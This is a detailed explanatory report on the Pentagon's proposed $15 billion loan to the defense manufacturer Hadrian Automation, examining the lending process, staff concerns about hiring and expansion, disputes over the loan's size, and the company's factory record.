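# Pentagon staff doubts about a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation

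## Hadrian, the Pentagon's lending office and the proposed loan

The Pentagon is considering a loan of $15 billion to Hadrian Automation, a California startup that makes precision parts for defense and aerospace in highly automated factories. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, broke the news on November 24, 2026, in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr.* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026), which drew on interviews and internal Pentagon records and reported that the money would build a dozen factories. The loan would be almost twice investors' valuation of the company that summer. One of those investors is 1789 Capital, the venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Pentagon staff had doubts about whether Hadrian could expand and hire quickly enough, according to documents described in *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), a summary of the ProPublica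 story on the finance site HedgeCo. A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the $15 billion figure and said the talks were in their "early stages."

### What Hadrian sells

Missiles and submarines contain many metal parts that have to match their drawings very closely. Traditionally, a machine shop cuts these parts in small batches, and a skilled machinist programs the cutting tool, sets up the job and measures the result. A shop that wants to double its output has to find more machinists as well as buy more machines.

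Chris Power, who founded Hadrian in 2020 and runs it, wants software and robots to do most of this work. The company's own software, Opus, schedules jobs in its factories and inspects their output. In *Manufacturing startup Hadrian to expand to Arizona*, an article for the trade publication Breaking Defense, Insinna (2025) quoted Power's goal of automating 80 to 90 percent of the process and making the rest easy enough that Hadrian can train people who are new to the trade. Power was discussing a new line of naval work, but he said the rest of the company uses the same model.

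At first Hadrian mainly sold parts. In July 2025 it began advertising a broader service it calls "factories-as-a-service." Hadrian can reorganize production at a customer's existing plant, or it can set up production of a part, an assembly or an entire product and do the manufacturing itself. The customer gets extra capacity without designing, equipping and staffing a new plant of its own. Power told Insinna that customers wanted Hadrian to "handle all of the manufacturing, not just precision components," and that the demand came mostly from programs that were hard to scale up or short of workers. He declined to name the programs or the customers.

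Where Hadrian supplies the plant, this kind of business needs a lot of money early, because someone has to buy the machines long before they have made enough parts to pay for themselves. The dozen factories in the Pentagon documents, which Hadrian would build with other defense companies and possibly commercial ones, sound a lot like factories-as-a-service on a much bigger scale. Hadrian says the proposal contemplated a consortium of manufacturers rather than a single company, according to *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026). A lender would want to know which members would own the plants and which would owe the money.

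### The Office of Strategic Capital

The lender would be the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a small and fairly new part of the Pentagon. Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, announced it on December 1, 2022. It was meant to help technologies that work in the laboratory but can fail to reach full production because few private investors will wait long enough for a factory to pay off. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026) traces the office's power to lend to the defense policy act that Congress passed in December 2023. As a pilot program, the act let OSC make loans, guarantee loans from private lenders and give technical assistance. OSC's authority to make new loans expires on October 1, 2028.

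The office is betting that cheap government loans can finance factories that would otherwise depend on expensive venture capital, according to *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026). Once a company has used the loans to grow, private investors and large contracts are supposed to follow.

Congress restricts OSC to 34 categories of technology, according to the text of the law as of April 2026, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital*. Hadrian could qualify under one of these, advanced manufacturing. The technology must also be dual-use, meaning that it cannot have only military applications. Precision machining meets that requirement because airliners and commercial rockets also need machined parts, but it is harder to argue that a factory making only munitions does.

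Another limit, much stricter on paper, requires at least 80 percent of the capital for "the specific technology" to come from outside the federal government. If that applied project by project, a $15 billion loan would require $60 billion of private money alongside it. But when OSC announced its first direct loans in the Federal Register's *Notice of Funding Availability* (2024), it measured the 80 percent across a whole industry and said it generally did not expect the rule to restrict individual projects. Those loans were for $150 million at most. A loan a hundred times larger takes up a much bigger share of any industry's capital, so the rule may restrict it even if measured that way.

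At the time of that notice, the office had $984 million to lend and invited companies to apply. A 2025 budget law funded up to $200 billion in loans and other assistance, half for critical minerals and half for the wider list of technologies. ProPublica reported in May 2026 that the office had largely switched to looking for companies itself, and that its new officials relied more on their personal networks. A former OSC official described the new attitude as "We're not going to wait for people to apply to us."

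David Lorch runs OSC, approves its loans and is a senior adviser to Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense. Lorch was previously a managing director at Cerberus Capital Management, according to Deep Tech Week's *Office of Strategic Capital*. Feinberg co-founded Cerberus.

### How an OSC loan gets made

OSC described its procedure in the 2024 notice, and the law fills in some of what the notice leaves out. In order, the steps are these:

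1. **Application.** The company files a short first part, which OSC and the White House budget office check for eligibility. They ask, among other things, whether the government would be the only user of the product and whether repayment would depend mostly on federal money. OSC then invites the applicants it likes to file a full second part.
2. **Staff review.** Staff examine the company's finances, contracts, target market, management team, operating plan and projections, and they can ask it to hire outside consultants. There are environmental, legal and technical checks as well. Doubts about whether a company can hire fast enough belong here.
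3. **Approval.** The findings go through an approval process inside OSC. The notice doesn't say who has the last word, but the law gives the power to lend to the director. He must weigh the national security or economic benefit, whether the loan would make the project happen sooner, and whether the borrower is creditworthy. The budget office separately evaluates the credit subsidy, which is the government's estimate, in today's money, of what the loan will cost it over its life. The government has to set aside funds for that cost at the start.
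4. **Conditional commitment.** OSC may now give the company a final term sheet and a letter promising to lend if the company first meets certain conditions.
5. **Remaining conditions.** The company works through the list. OSC may bring in advisers for further checks, such as an independent engineering assessment or an appraisal.
6. **Closing and payment.** The two sides sign the binding loan documents, and the money can start to flow.

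The notice gives little detail about the last step. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office has made large industrial loans for much longer, and its procedure is more explicit. The borrower and lender sign the definitive documents at closing, but further conditions still apply before any money goes out (Department of Energy, 2024). OSC need not follow the same rules, but large construction loans are often structured this way so that the lender can stop paying if construction goes badly. For an OSC loan, the Pentagon has to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days *after* it uses its lending power.

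OSC can announce a conditional commitment before all the checks on a loan are complete, as a recent deal shows. On October 26, 2026, it announced a $150 million commitment to Stoke Space, a Washington State company developing reusable rockets. The loan would help pay for a second launchpad at Cape Canaveral, alongside private capital. The pad is for Nova Block 2, a larger rocket that Stoke plans to introduce in 2029, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Stoke Space lines up $150M Pentagon loan for a second launch pad*. Stoke did not receive the money that day. It still had to satisfy "various financial, legal, technical, investment, due diligence, and other requirements" before closing, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026). The Department of War's *The Office of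 Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* used nearly the same language for a drone manufacturer and called the additional steps "customary."

These conditions can put an announced loan in doubt. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a conditional loan of $80 million to ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company that refines rare-earth elements. About six months later, ProPublica recounts, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon might not lend the money. After the announcement, officials had become concerned about ReElement's revenue projections and its ability to scale up its technology. The concern about scaling up is similar to one that Pentagon staff have raised about Hadrian.

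Hadrian is much earlier in this process than Stoke or ReElement. Staff have reviewed the proposal closely enough to write down concerns, so it is somewhere in the first two steps. The Pentagon has not announced a conditional commitment to the company, and Lorch would have to approve one before the Pentagon could make it.

It is less clear how closely OSC would follow the 2024 steps for a loan like this one. They were written under a different administration, for equipment loans of $10 million to $150 million. The law still calls for an application, but it lets the director decide its form and contents. OSC generally vetted companies for many months, an official told ProPublica, but it completed a $620 million deal with the magnet maker Vulcan Elements within weeks after staff heard that it was a White House priority. The list above is therefore a good guide to what has to happen before Hadrian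 gets any money, but a weaker guide to how long each step would take or how thorough it would be.

### How a loan differs from other federal money

Loans, contracts and grants leave the government in very different positions, though news coverage tends to call them all "awards." Suppose the Pentagon puts $100 million into a parts factory.

With a grant, the company keeps the money as long as it spends it as agreed. With a purchase contract, the Pentagon gets $100 million worth of parts in return, and can usually refuse to pay for any that never arrive.

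If the Pentagon buys equity, it owns part of the company. The shares would be worth $200 million if the company doubled in value, and probably nothing if it failed.

With a loan, the Pentagon is owed its $100 million back on a schedule, plus interest, and gets no more than that however well the company does. In exchange, it is repaid before shareholders get anything if the company fails. For example, if the Pentagon is the failed company's only lender and the company's assets sell for $60 million, the Pentagon takes the $60 million and loses the other $40 million, and the shareholders get nothing.

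This is why a lender and a venture investor can reasonably disagree about the same company. A one-in-ten chance that Hadrian becomes enormous might be a good reason to buy its shares, but it is a poor reason to lend it money, because the lender earns only interest in the one good case and may lose most of its money in the other nine. A lender mostly needs to know whether Hadrian will open its factories, hire workers and sell enough to cover the payments.

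The government has begun to mix these forms. Alongside the Vulcan loan, it was to take a $50 million stake in the company, with the right to buy more later. As of May 2026, OSC had no authority of its own to buy shares, and the Congressional Research Service listed whether to grant that authority as a question for Congress. Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that draft provisions of the 2027 defense policy bill would do so. If a Hadrian loan came with shares, taxpayers would get part of any gain in the company's value, but Hadrian would still have to repay the $15 billion from its factories' earnings.

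## What the internal documents say about the staff's doubts

The Pentagon has not published its documents on the Hadrian loan. Almost everything outsiders know about them comes from a story by Faturechi and Davis, the ProPublica reporters who reviewed them, and other outlets have mostly summarized that story. The story includes the staff's doubts about Hadrian's growth and hiring, but also criticism from former officials and the reporters themselves, which readers could easily mistake for the staff's.

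### The proposal in the documents

According to the documents, the loan would pay for a dozen "automated factories" to expand production of munitions, drones and other equipment. Hadrian would partner with other defense companies and potentially commercial ones. The US military is short of some munitions because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but Faturechi and Davis write that it is unclear whether the factories are meant to fix those shortages. Dewey also lists submarine components among the products, but doesn't attribute this to the documents.

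"Munitions" is vague here. Hadrian already makes precision parts for defense companies, and making more of them would extend that business. Assembling complete missiles, with their explosives and propellant, would be a much bigger step. A lender would want to know which of these the loan would fund.

Faturechi and Davis attribute the $15 billion figure to "interviews and records" together, so it may have come from a document or from an official. The Pentagon disputes the figure.

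Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026), which summarizes the ProPublica story, reports that the factories could shift to commercial work, according to one Pentagon document. That line may well be there to satisfy the dual-use requirement. It is a weak answer to that requirement, though, because the factories could be able to switch and still have no commercial customers, and an aircraft maker has to approve a new supplier before buying from it.

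*Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's documents about the loan also cite Hadrian's August 2026 funding round, in which investors put in $1.37 billion at a valuation of $7.87 billion. This is the most weakly sourced item of all, because Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan and draws on other outlets' reporting. Lenders ordinarily note such rounds, since new equity absorbs losses before the lender does. 1789 Capital took a large part in the round, but the reference doesn't show whether staff considered its involvement.

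If Erfan is right, the reference shows that at least one of the documents was written between August and late November 2026.

Much of the description probably came from Hadrian. Raw Story reports that a White House official said the company approached the Pentagon with the proposal. Loan staff normally begin by writing down what the borrower wants to do with the money, so the dozen factories are probably Hadrian's plan. Their inclusion in a Pentagon document doesn't mean that anyone there has concluded they are necessary or feasible. When the staff raised concerns, however, they were giving their own judgment.

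### The doubts that staff recorded

In the key sentence, Faturechi and Davis write that staff raised "several concerns about Hadrian, including its ability to expand and hire fast enough." They attribute this to the documents rather than to interviews. They quote the phrase "automated factories" but paraphrase the concerns, so the staff's own wording could be milder or harsher.

The coverage gives two specific doubts, that Hadrian may not expand fast enough and that it may not hire fast enough. The words "several" and "including" imply that there are others, which could be minor or more serious than these two. The coverage doesn't identify them, so naming a particular worry, such as Hadrian's software or its political connections, would be a guess.

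Both known doubts are about speed. Staff could believe that Hadrian's machines work and its parts are good, and still doubt that it can open a dozen factories on time. The coverage includes no schedule, so what "fast enough" means is unclear.

Delay would make the Pentagon wait longer for its munitions and leave it, as a lender, depending on a company whose debts were growing before its sales did. If the $15 billion were split evenly, so that each factory cost $1.25 billion, and the interest rate were 5 percent, a finished factory with nobody to run it would add $62.5 million a year in interest while earning nothing.

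Hadrian was already planning to nearly triple its workforce without the loan. In August, Power said the company would grow from 700 workers to 2,000 over the next year, according to Manufacturing Dive. A dozen more factories would need still more people. The scale of the hiring alone gave staff reason to ask where the workers would come from.

Other accounts of the staff's concerns differ slightly from ProPublica's. The HedgeCo summary, *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*, omits the word "several," so expansion and hiring appear to be the staff's only concerns. Erfan puts the concerns under the heading "Red Flags Inside the Pentagon" and says staff asked whether Hadrian could "even" grow and hire fast enough, which is stronger than ProPublica's wording.

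### Criticism from people outside the review

The phrase "largely untested track record" is Faturechi and Davis's own description of Hadrian. They use it near the top of their story and don't attribute it to a document or an official. Staff may well agree with it, but the coverage doesn't show that they do.

The reporters' phrase is also a different criticism from the staff's. Readers can check it against what Hadrian has delivered, whereas the staff's doubts are mostly about things that haven't happened yet. A company with an excellent record at a few factories can still be unable to open a dozen at once, and one with almost no record might turn out to be very good at hiring.

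Former Defense Department officials objected to the size and structure of the loan. They told ProPublica that it could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayer money, because the government might end up paying Hadrian the money it needs to repay the loan. That objection would apply even if Hadrian hired everyone it needed on time.

A former official familiar with OSC was more worried about the office itself. Raw Story relays this person's warning that such a large loan could damage OSC's credibility with the incoming Congress, and their complaint that some senior leaders apparently saw the office as "a pot of money" for deals it was never meant to make. The coverage doesn't say whether the former official had seen the Hadrian file.

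A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the sum, said the size under discussion was not extraordinary and denied that political connections affect funding, according to Kimmins (2026), in *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*. Neither Kimmins nor Raw Story reports any denial that staff had raised concerns. The lack of a reported denial is weak evidence that the concerns are real, because agencies often refuse to discuss internal reviews.

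Hadrian did not respond to ProPublica before the story ran. Faisal notes that the company later said the story had mischaracterized the talks. The consortium that Hadrian described could partly resolve the doubt about hiring. Hadrian would need to find fewer workers if established manufacturers staffed and ran some of the twelve factories, but the consortium would make little difference to hiring if Hadrian ran them all and its partners only bought the output.

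### How much the documents can prove

The coverage doesn't give the documents' number, authors, titles or exact dates, but there must be at least two, since ProPublica refers to "documents" and Raw Story singles one out. They could be emails, slides or drafts of a formal review. A lender would treat one analyst's email very differently from a review team's memo, though both would count as staff raising concerns. "Pentagon staff" might also include people outside OSC.

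Even so, staff very probably did write something close to what ProPublica's Hadrian story describes. ProPublica has obtained internal records on OSC's lending before. For its story on the Vulcan loan, it used Defense Department records and interviews to trace the loan request to Peter Navarro, a White House adviser. Other outlets have repeated the Hadrian report, but they add no evidence because they all rely on ProPublica for this point.

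The implications of these concerns for the loan are much less certain. Part of a reviewer's job is to list what could go wrong, and careful reviewers do this whether they support or oppose a loan. A review of a $15 billion loan to a six-year-old company would be more alarming if it raised no question about growth.

A concern about hiring is weak evidence that a startup will default if staff raise it about most startups. Suppose they note it for every startup that later defaults and for nine out of ten that repay. Finding the note in a company's file would then raise the odds of default by only about 11 percent. The note would be much more informative if staff rarely wrote one, or if they had called the problem a reason to refuse the loan. The coverage doesn't report how often OSC staff raise this concern, or any recommendation to refuse or approve the loan.

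Investigative reporters naturally look for lines that raise questions about a deal. The same documents may also contain praise for Hadrian's technology or an argument that the Pentagon badly needs the factories, and readers of the coverage would not know.

### What a full credit memo would contain

Lending staff usually collect their findings in a credit memo, which approvers read before deciding on a loan. Formats differ, but a complete memo for a project like this one would cover roughly the subjects below.

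| Part of the memo | What a lender would expect to find | What the coverage gives for Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | The legal entity that owes the money, its owners and any guarantors | Hadrian, with unnamed partners |
| Amount and use | The full budget for land, buildings, machines and early wages, and who else is paying | A disputed $15 billion for a dozen factories |
| Terms | Interest rate, repayment dates and any shares for the lender | Nothing |
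| Construction and hiring | Sites, opening dates and the number of workers each factory needs | Doubts about speed, but no schedule |
| Repayment | Signed contracts and sales forecasts, including a bad case | The possibility of commercial work |
| Collateral | What the lender could seize and sell after a default | Nothing |
| Risks | Each risk, its likely cost and what would reduce it | Two of "several" concerns |
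| Conclusion | A risk rating and a recommendation | Nothing |

Some of the gaps are normal at this stage, because the Pentagon and Hadrian may not have agreed on terms yet. By contrast, the terms of OSC's largest recent deal, a conditional loan to the chip company Wolfspeed, are public. According to *Wolfspeed loan* (Dina, 2026), OSC would lend up to $1.5 billion over 30 years, and the Pentagon would get warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 7.5 percent of the company.

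The gap in the row on risks matters more for interpreting the staff's doubts, because a memo normally pairs each risk with a way to reduce it. Staff who doubted Hadrian's hiring could, for example, have proposed paying for two factories first and releasing money for the third only once those two had enough workers. Their doubt would then support a smaller or slower loan. If staff had concluded that no such condition would work, their doubt would be a strong argument against lending at all. The published sentence is consistent with both possibilities.

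A congressional inquiry may reveal some of the missing material. Dewey reports that in November 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat and the likely next chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Hadrian for records of its communications with 1789 Capital. But a borrower doesn't normally receive its lender's internal credit review, so the staff's assessment would probably have to come from the Pentagon.

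## How large the loan would be, and the dispute over $15 billion

The only public figure for the size of the Hadrian loan is $15 billion, and a Pentagon spokesperson disputes it.

The $15 billion figure was still in the headline on November 30, when Defense One republished the ProPublica story by Faturechi and Davis (2026), *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan*. This only weakly supports the figure, since outlets rarely change a republished story unless someone has proved an error.

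### What the Pentagon and Hadrian have said

Kimmins gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's reply. The spokesperson disputed the figure and argued that a loan of the size being discussed would not be unusual, because the Pentagon had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals that it had not yet announced.

That last remark suggests that the Hadrian loan runs into the billions and may be larger than anything OSC has announced. To defend a $300 million loan, the spokesperson could have cited OSC's public $1.5 billion commitment to Wolfspeed, but instead pointed to unannounced multibillion-dollar deals. The published remark is a paraphrase, though, so this inference could be wrong.

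On November 27, Faisal reported Hadrian's statement that the loan was meant for a consortium of manufacturers. A day later, The Intellectualist (2026), in *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan*, reported Hadrian as saying the talks concern "a broader industrial partnership." Neither article names the person at Hadrian who said this or the outlet that first reported it, so the statement can't be traced to its original source. The two versions are similar enough to come from the same statement, and if they do, the second doesn't corroborate the first. Faisal also quotes an administration official who called the proposal "extremely early stage," again without saying where the quotation comes from.

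Hadrian probably said something like this. It would be an oddly specific thing to invent, and it partly matches ProPublica's account, in which Hadrian would build the factories with other defense companies. But "consortium" could mean that several companies would borrow the money, or that Hadrian would borrow all of it and spend some on its partners' plants.

No one has publicly offered another number. Kimmins, Faisal and International Business Times' *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup In Talks For Reported $15 Billion Pentagon Loan* (2026) don't give one. The HedgeCo summary, *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*, comes closest with "as much as $15 billion," but this appears to be HedgeCo's rewording. Faturechi and Davis wrote that the Pentagon was considering "extending $15 billion."

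The disputed $15 billion figure could also be too low. Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg reported that Hadrian was discussing raising as much as $1 billion at a valuation of about $7.5 billion. A Hadrian spokesperson called the information "inaccurate," according to The Next Web's *Hadrian's reported $7.5bn round and the physical-AI rush*. In August the company raised $1.37 billion at a valuation of $7.87 billion, both higher than Bloomberg had reported. Hadrian's response is limited evidence of what the Pentagon meant, but the Pentagon's statement about the loan is as compatible with a larger sum as with a smaller one.

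### How both accounts could be true

The $15 billion could be a ceiling. OSC usually announces its loans as "up to" a given amount, as in Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Offers Up to $450 Million Loan* (2026), about the drone maker Neros. But those words are easily omitted. The Pentagon's announcement in Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Pledges $1.5 Billion Conditional Loan to Wolfspeed* (2026) calls the Wolfspeed loan "a $1.5 billion conditional loan commitment," while Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed receives conditional $1.5bn loan commitment from US Department of War* describes the same commitment as "up to" $1.5 billion. A draft term sheet for the Hadrian loan would settle the question, because it would give the maximum and the conditions for drawing each part of it.

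The $15 billion could also be the cost of the whole program, including private money. According to the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026), the Navy is putting $900 million into Hadrian's submarine work alongside $1.5 billion of private capital, which makes $2.4 billion altogether. If the $15 billion were divided in the same proportions, the federal part would be about $5.6 billion. According to EconoTimes' *6K Receives Conditional U.S. Loan Commitment of Up to $250 Million*, OSC would lend up to $250 million to 6K, a maker of battery materials, and projected another $250 million of private capital, though it named no investors. A similar even split would put the Hadrian loan at $7.5 billion.

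This explanation is right only if the reporters, or the officials they relied on, confused the project's budget with its loan. Such mistakes happen, but Faturechi and Davis consistently describe the $15 billion as the loan. Any full loan application should contain a table of the project's funding sources, which would show who was right.

If several companies are borrowing, the Pentagon could be discussing $15 billion in total and much less for Hadrian. The Energy Department, for example, guaranteed up to $12 billion of loans for two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. Reports often give that as one number, but the department made separate guarantees to several of the plant's owners. Working out how much Hadrian could owe would require knowing who the borrowers are and whether each one guarantees the others' debts. If Hadrian borrowed $5 billion and its partners borrowed $10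 billion, Hadrian would owe $5 billion if each company were responsible only for its own loan, but could owe all $15 billion if it had guaranteed the rest.

The $15 billion figure could also be out of date, or it could be Hadrian's opening request. The company reportedly brought the proposal to the Pentagon, and borrowers often ask for more than they expect to get. If Erfan is right, at least one of the Pentagon's documents dates from August or later, but there has been plenty of time since then for the amount to shrink. Dated drafts would show whether the amount fell.

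Hadrian's reply, if reported accurately, best fits the explanation that several companies would share the loan. The spokesperson's remarks fit all four explanations, and more than one could be true. For example, the $15 billion could be a ceiling on a loan to several companies.

Evidence of the loan's size could come from Congress before the Pentagon announces anything. Representative Raskin gave Hadrian until December 7 to hand over investment agreements, communications and financial records, according to International Business Times. Those records may contain a figure if Hadrian gave one to the August investors, who would have had good reason to ask about any large planned debt.

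### The loan beside other government loans

OSC's public deals help in judging the spokesperson's claim that the size is not extraordinary. The table combines the loans Dewey lists with smaller ones to 6K, Stoke Space and ReElement. Most of the amounts are maximums, and most of the loans are conditional.

| Borrower | What it makes | Amount announced | How many times larger $15 billion is |
|---|---|---|---|
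| Wolfspeed | Silicon carbide chips | $1.5 billion | 10 |
| Performance Drone Works | Drones and components | $820 million | 18 |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | $620 million | 24 |
| Phoenix Tailings | Rare-earth metals | $500 million | 30 |
| Neros | Drones | $450 million | 33 |
| 6K | Battery materials | $250 million | 60 |
| MP Materials | Rare earths | $150 million | 100 |
| Stoke Space | Rockets | $150 million | 100 |
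| ReElement | Refined rare earths | $80 million | 188 |

OSC's nine announced deals total about $4.5 billion. A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be more than three times that, which would make it extraordinary by OSC's public record. Even the $5.6 billion version would be almost four times the Wolfspeed commitment. The spokesperson could still be right if the unannounced deals are large enough, which will be easy to check once the Pentagon announces them.

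OSC's loan offer to Wolfspeed shows that the office will take a large risk on a troubled borrower. Dina reports that the offer came only a year after the company left bankruptcy. But Wolfspeed was already an established chipmaker, and it plans to use some of the money to upgrade existing production. Hadrian would have to build most of the business that must repay its loan.

OSC has room for a $15 billion loan, which would use 15 percent of the $100 billion in loans and other assistance that the 2025 budget law funded for technologies outside critical minerals. With that much to lend, the office may come to regard multibillion-dollar loans as normal, regardless of its past lending.

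The Energy Department has backed borrowing on this scale. In January 2025 it agreed to guarantee up to $15 billion of borrowing by PG&E, a large California utility. A month earlier it had completed a loan of up to $9.63 billion for three battery plants to BlueOval SK, a joint venture between Ford and the Korean battery maker SK On. Both deals were unusually large for the department. According to a reporter's March 2025 email to the department, in the ToxicDocs archive, the total under the Biden administration was $107.7 billion for 53 projects, or about $2 billion each.

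Hadrian stands out most for its small size as a borrower. PG&E has millions of customers who pay regulated electricity bills, and its shares were worth more than twice its loan at the time. BlueOval SK was a new company, but it had two large parents, one of which planned to use the company's batteries in its own vehicles. A consortium of established manufacturers might give the Hadrian loan similar support if they were legally responsible for repaying it. If they were only customers or suppliers, the Pentagon would be relying on a startup to repay a utility-sized loan.

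### What $15 billion would buy

The average of $1.25 billion per factory offers a rough check on whether the total makes sense. The actual split would be uneven, because a plant that machines brackets costs much less than one that fills warheads.

Hadrian's factory in Mesa, Arizona, cost $200 million, according to Manufacturing Dive, so the average new factory would cost more than six times as much. The submarine program's cost per factory is closer to that average. Washington Technology's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) describes the $2.4 billion as a plan for three facilities, or $800 million each. At that price, a dozen would cost $9.6 billion, which is $5.4 billion less than the loan.

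Ordinary costs could account for the difference. Munitions plants need blast protection and wide empty spaces around them, and some of the loan could pay for materials and wages before the first sales or for interest during construction. The BlueOval SK loan came to $3.2 billion per plant, so $1.25 billion is not absurd for a big factory.

Sources disagree about what the $2.4 billion covers, which weakens the check. Manufacturing Dive attributes the whole sum to the one facility Hadrian has opened in Alabama. If that is correct, a dozen similar plants would cost almost $29 billion, and $15 billion would be too little. Either way, a lender would need a budget for each site before deciding whether $15 billion was the right amount.

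### Why the company's valuation is a weak test

The loan is most often compared with the value of Hadrian itself. It would be 1.9 times the $7.87 billion at which investors valued the company in August. Banks often lend borrowers twice what they own when the purchase can secure the loan, as a house does for a mortgage.

Lenders mainly look at collateral and cash flow, the money left over from sales after the borrower pays its running costs. A dozen new factories should add to both. Because those factories don't exist yet, August's valuation can reflect only the hope that they will be built.

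The valuation is also fragile. Investors bought $1.37 billion of shares, about 17 percent of the company if the valuation includes the new money, as it usually does. The $7.87 billion figure applies the price they paid to all the shares. If Hadrian's factories failed, the company could not sell itself for $7.87 billion, because the failure would have destroyed most of its value.

In January 2026 investors valued Hadrian at $1.6 billion, according to The Robot Report, and its valuation rose almost fivefold over about the next seven months. A $15 billion loan would have been more than nine times the company's value in January and less than twice its value in August. Hadrian won large military contracts in between, but lending to it is unlikely to have become five times safer.

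Part of that rise may reflect the government's own support. The Navy committed $900 million in March, between the two rounds, and investors in the August round could reasonably have expected more federal money to follow. If they did, it would be circular for the Pentagon to treat the price they paid as independent evidence that Hadrian can handle a huge federal loan.

On the other hand, experienced investors set the price. WCM Investment Management and Baillie Gifford were among the five firms that co-led the August round, and JPMorganChase's Strategic Investment Group was an anchor investor. These investors presumably examined Hadrian's finances more closely than any outsider has. But they were deciding whether to buy shares, which is an easier test for a company to pass than whether to lend it money.

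### How little equity would stand behind the loan

The loan's size relative to Hadrian's valuation is a problem because the shareholders, who would take the first losses, have invested very little compared with $15 billion.

Hadrian had raised more than $700 million of private capital before August, including a $260 million round in July 2025, according to Robotics Press' company profile, *Hadrian*. The $1.37 billion raised in August brings the total to roughly $2.1 billion. A $15 billion Pentagon loan would be about seven times that amount.

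Suppose, generously, that Hadrian still had all $2.1 billion from investors and put it into the new factories along with the loan, for a total cost of $17.1 billion. If the factories turned out to be worth 12 percent less than that, the investors' money would be gone, and any further fall would leave the Pentagon owed more than the factories were worth. With the even split between loan and investors' money that OSC projected for 6K, the value could fall by half before the lender faced a loss. New industrial plants can easily lose more than 12 percent of their value, because a buyer will pay for standard machine tools but not much for foundations and fixtures built around someone else's product.

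The real cushion is probably smaller. Hadrian has already spent some of the $2.1 billion on its existing factories and operations. The submarine program also depends on $1.5 billion of private capital, which is more than the August round. Some of that may come from lenders or partners, but any money from Hadrian's shareholders can't also pay for munitions plants. Hadrian has a factory loan arranged by Morgan Stanley too, and the lenders may have first claim on some of its machines.

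A high valuation does help a lender if Hadrian sells more shares. At August's price, another $3 billion would buy investors about 28 percent of the company. OSC could require Hadrian to raise that money while the share price was still high, before OSC released any of the loan. If OSC waited until the factories were in trouble, new investors would probably pay much less for the shares.

Even $5.1 billion of equity would be only a quarter of the combined funding. To match the even split at 6K, Hadrian and its partners would have to raise $15 billion of private money. Which other companies are in the consortium, and how much they would invest, therefore matters almost as much as the size of the loan.

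## What Hadrian has built and delivered so far

Faturechi and Davis called Hadrian's track record "largely untested." That is true of its big factories, which are too new to have much of a record, but less fair to its machined parts, which customers have been buying since at least 2023.

A lender would test both with numbers. It would check whether each plant opened on time and on budget, how many parts it ships, and how many arrive late or fail inspection. It would also check how much customers pay, whether they order again, and whether an auditor has checked the accounts.

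Hadrian is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish its actual building costs, late deliveries, defect rates, reorders or audited accounts, and it hasn't. Outsiders can find rough opening dates for its factories, planned costs, the size of two military contracts, some customers' names and a few remarks about revenue. The Pentagon's staff can ask for the missing information, so they may know far more about Hadrian than anyone who has written about it.

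### The factories

A factory can be called open when officials cut the ribbon, when it ships its first part or when it reaches full production, and these events can be years apart. The table combines *What We Build*, Hadrian's own list of its factories, with press and government accounts.

| Site | Planned or begun | Opened | Square feet | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne, California (Factory 1) | Before November 2021 | Before November 2021 | 20,000 | Research and early orders |
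| Torrance, California (Factory 2) | November 2021 | 2022 or 2024, depending on the account | 100,000 | About 10,000 parts a month in 2025 |
| Torrance (Factory X) | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | Research and development |
| Mesa, Arizona (Factory 3) | Announced July 2025 | January 2026 | 270,000 to 290,000 | Some parts, quantity unknown |
| Cherokee, Alabama (Factory 4) | Naval plant planned by July 2025 | March 2026 (ceremony) | 2.2 million | Still being fitted out in September 2026 |
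| Red River Army Depot, Texas | Contract March 2026 | Due March 2027 | Unknown | None yet |

Only the Torrance factory has a history long enough to judge. Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm, says work there began in November 2021. Hadrian lists the factory under 2022, perhaps the year the company moved in, but Power told Insinna that Hadrian launched it in 2024 and "scaled it in about five quarters." Counting from November 2021 to the end of those five quarters, Hadrian took about three and a half years to bring one fairly small plant up to the output it wanted. Later plants should take less time because they can reuse the software Hadrian wrote during that period.

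Mesa did go faster. In August 2024 Power expected the next factory to launch in the last quarter of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world* (2024). When Hadrian announced the Mesa site the following July, it promised a fully operational plant by January 2026. BriefGlance's *Hadrian Fortifies Leadership to Build America's Future Arsenal* and Robotics Press date the opening to that month. That was within weeks of the date Power had given 17 months earlier, which is a good result for any manufacturer.

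Mesa's output is much less clear. BriefGlance describes the plant as "already producing aerospace and defense components," which could mean that a few machines are running or all of them. In March, Robotics Press said it could not establish how much of the plant's capacity was in use. Later accounts of the plant's cost repeat Hadrian's $200 million estimate from before it opened, so they don't show whether the company kept to its budget.

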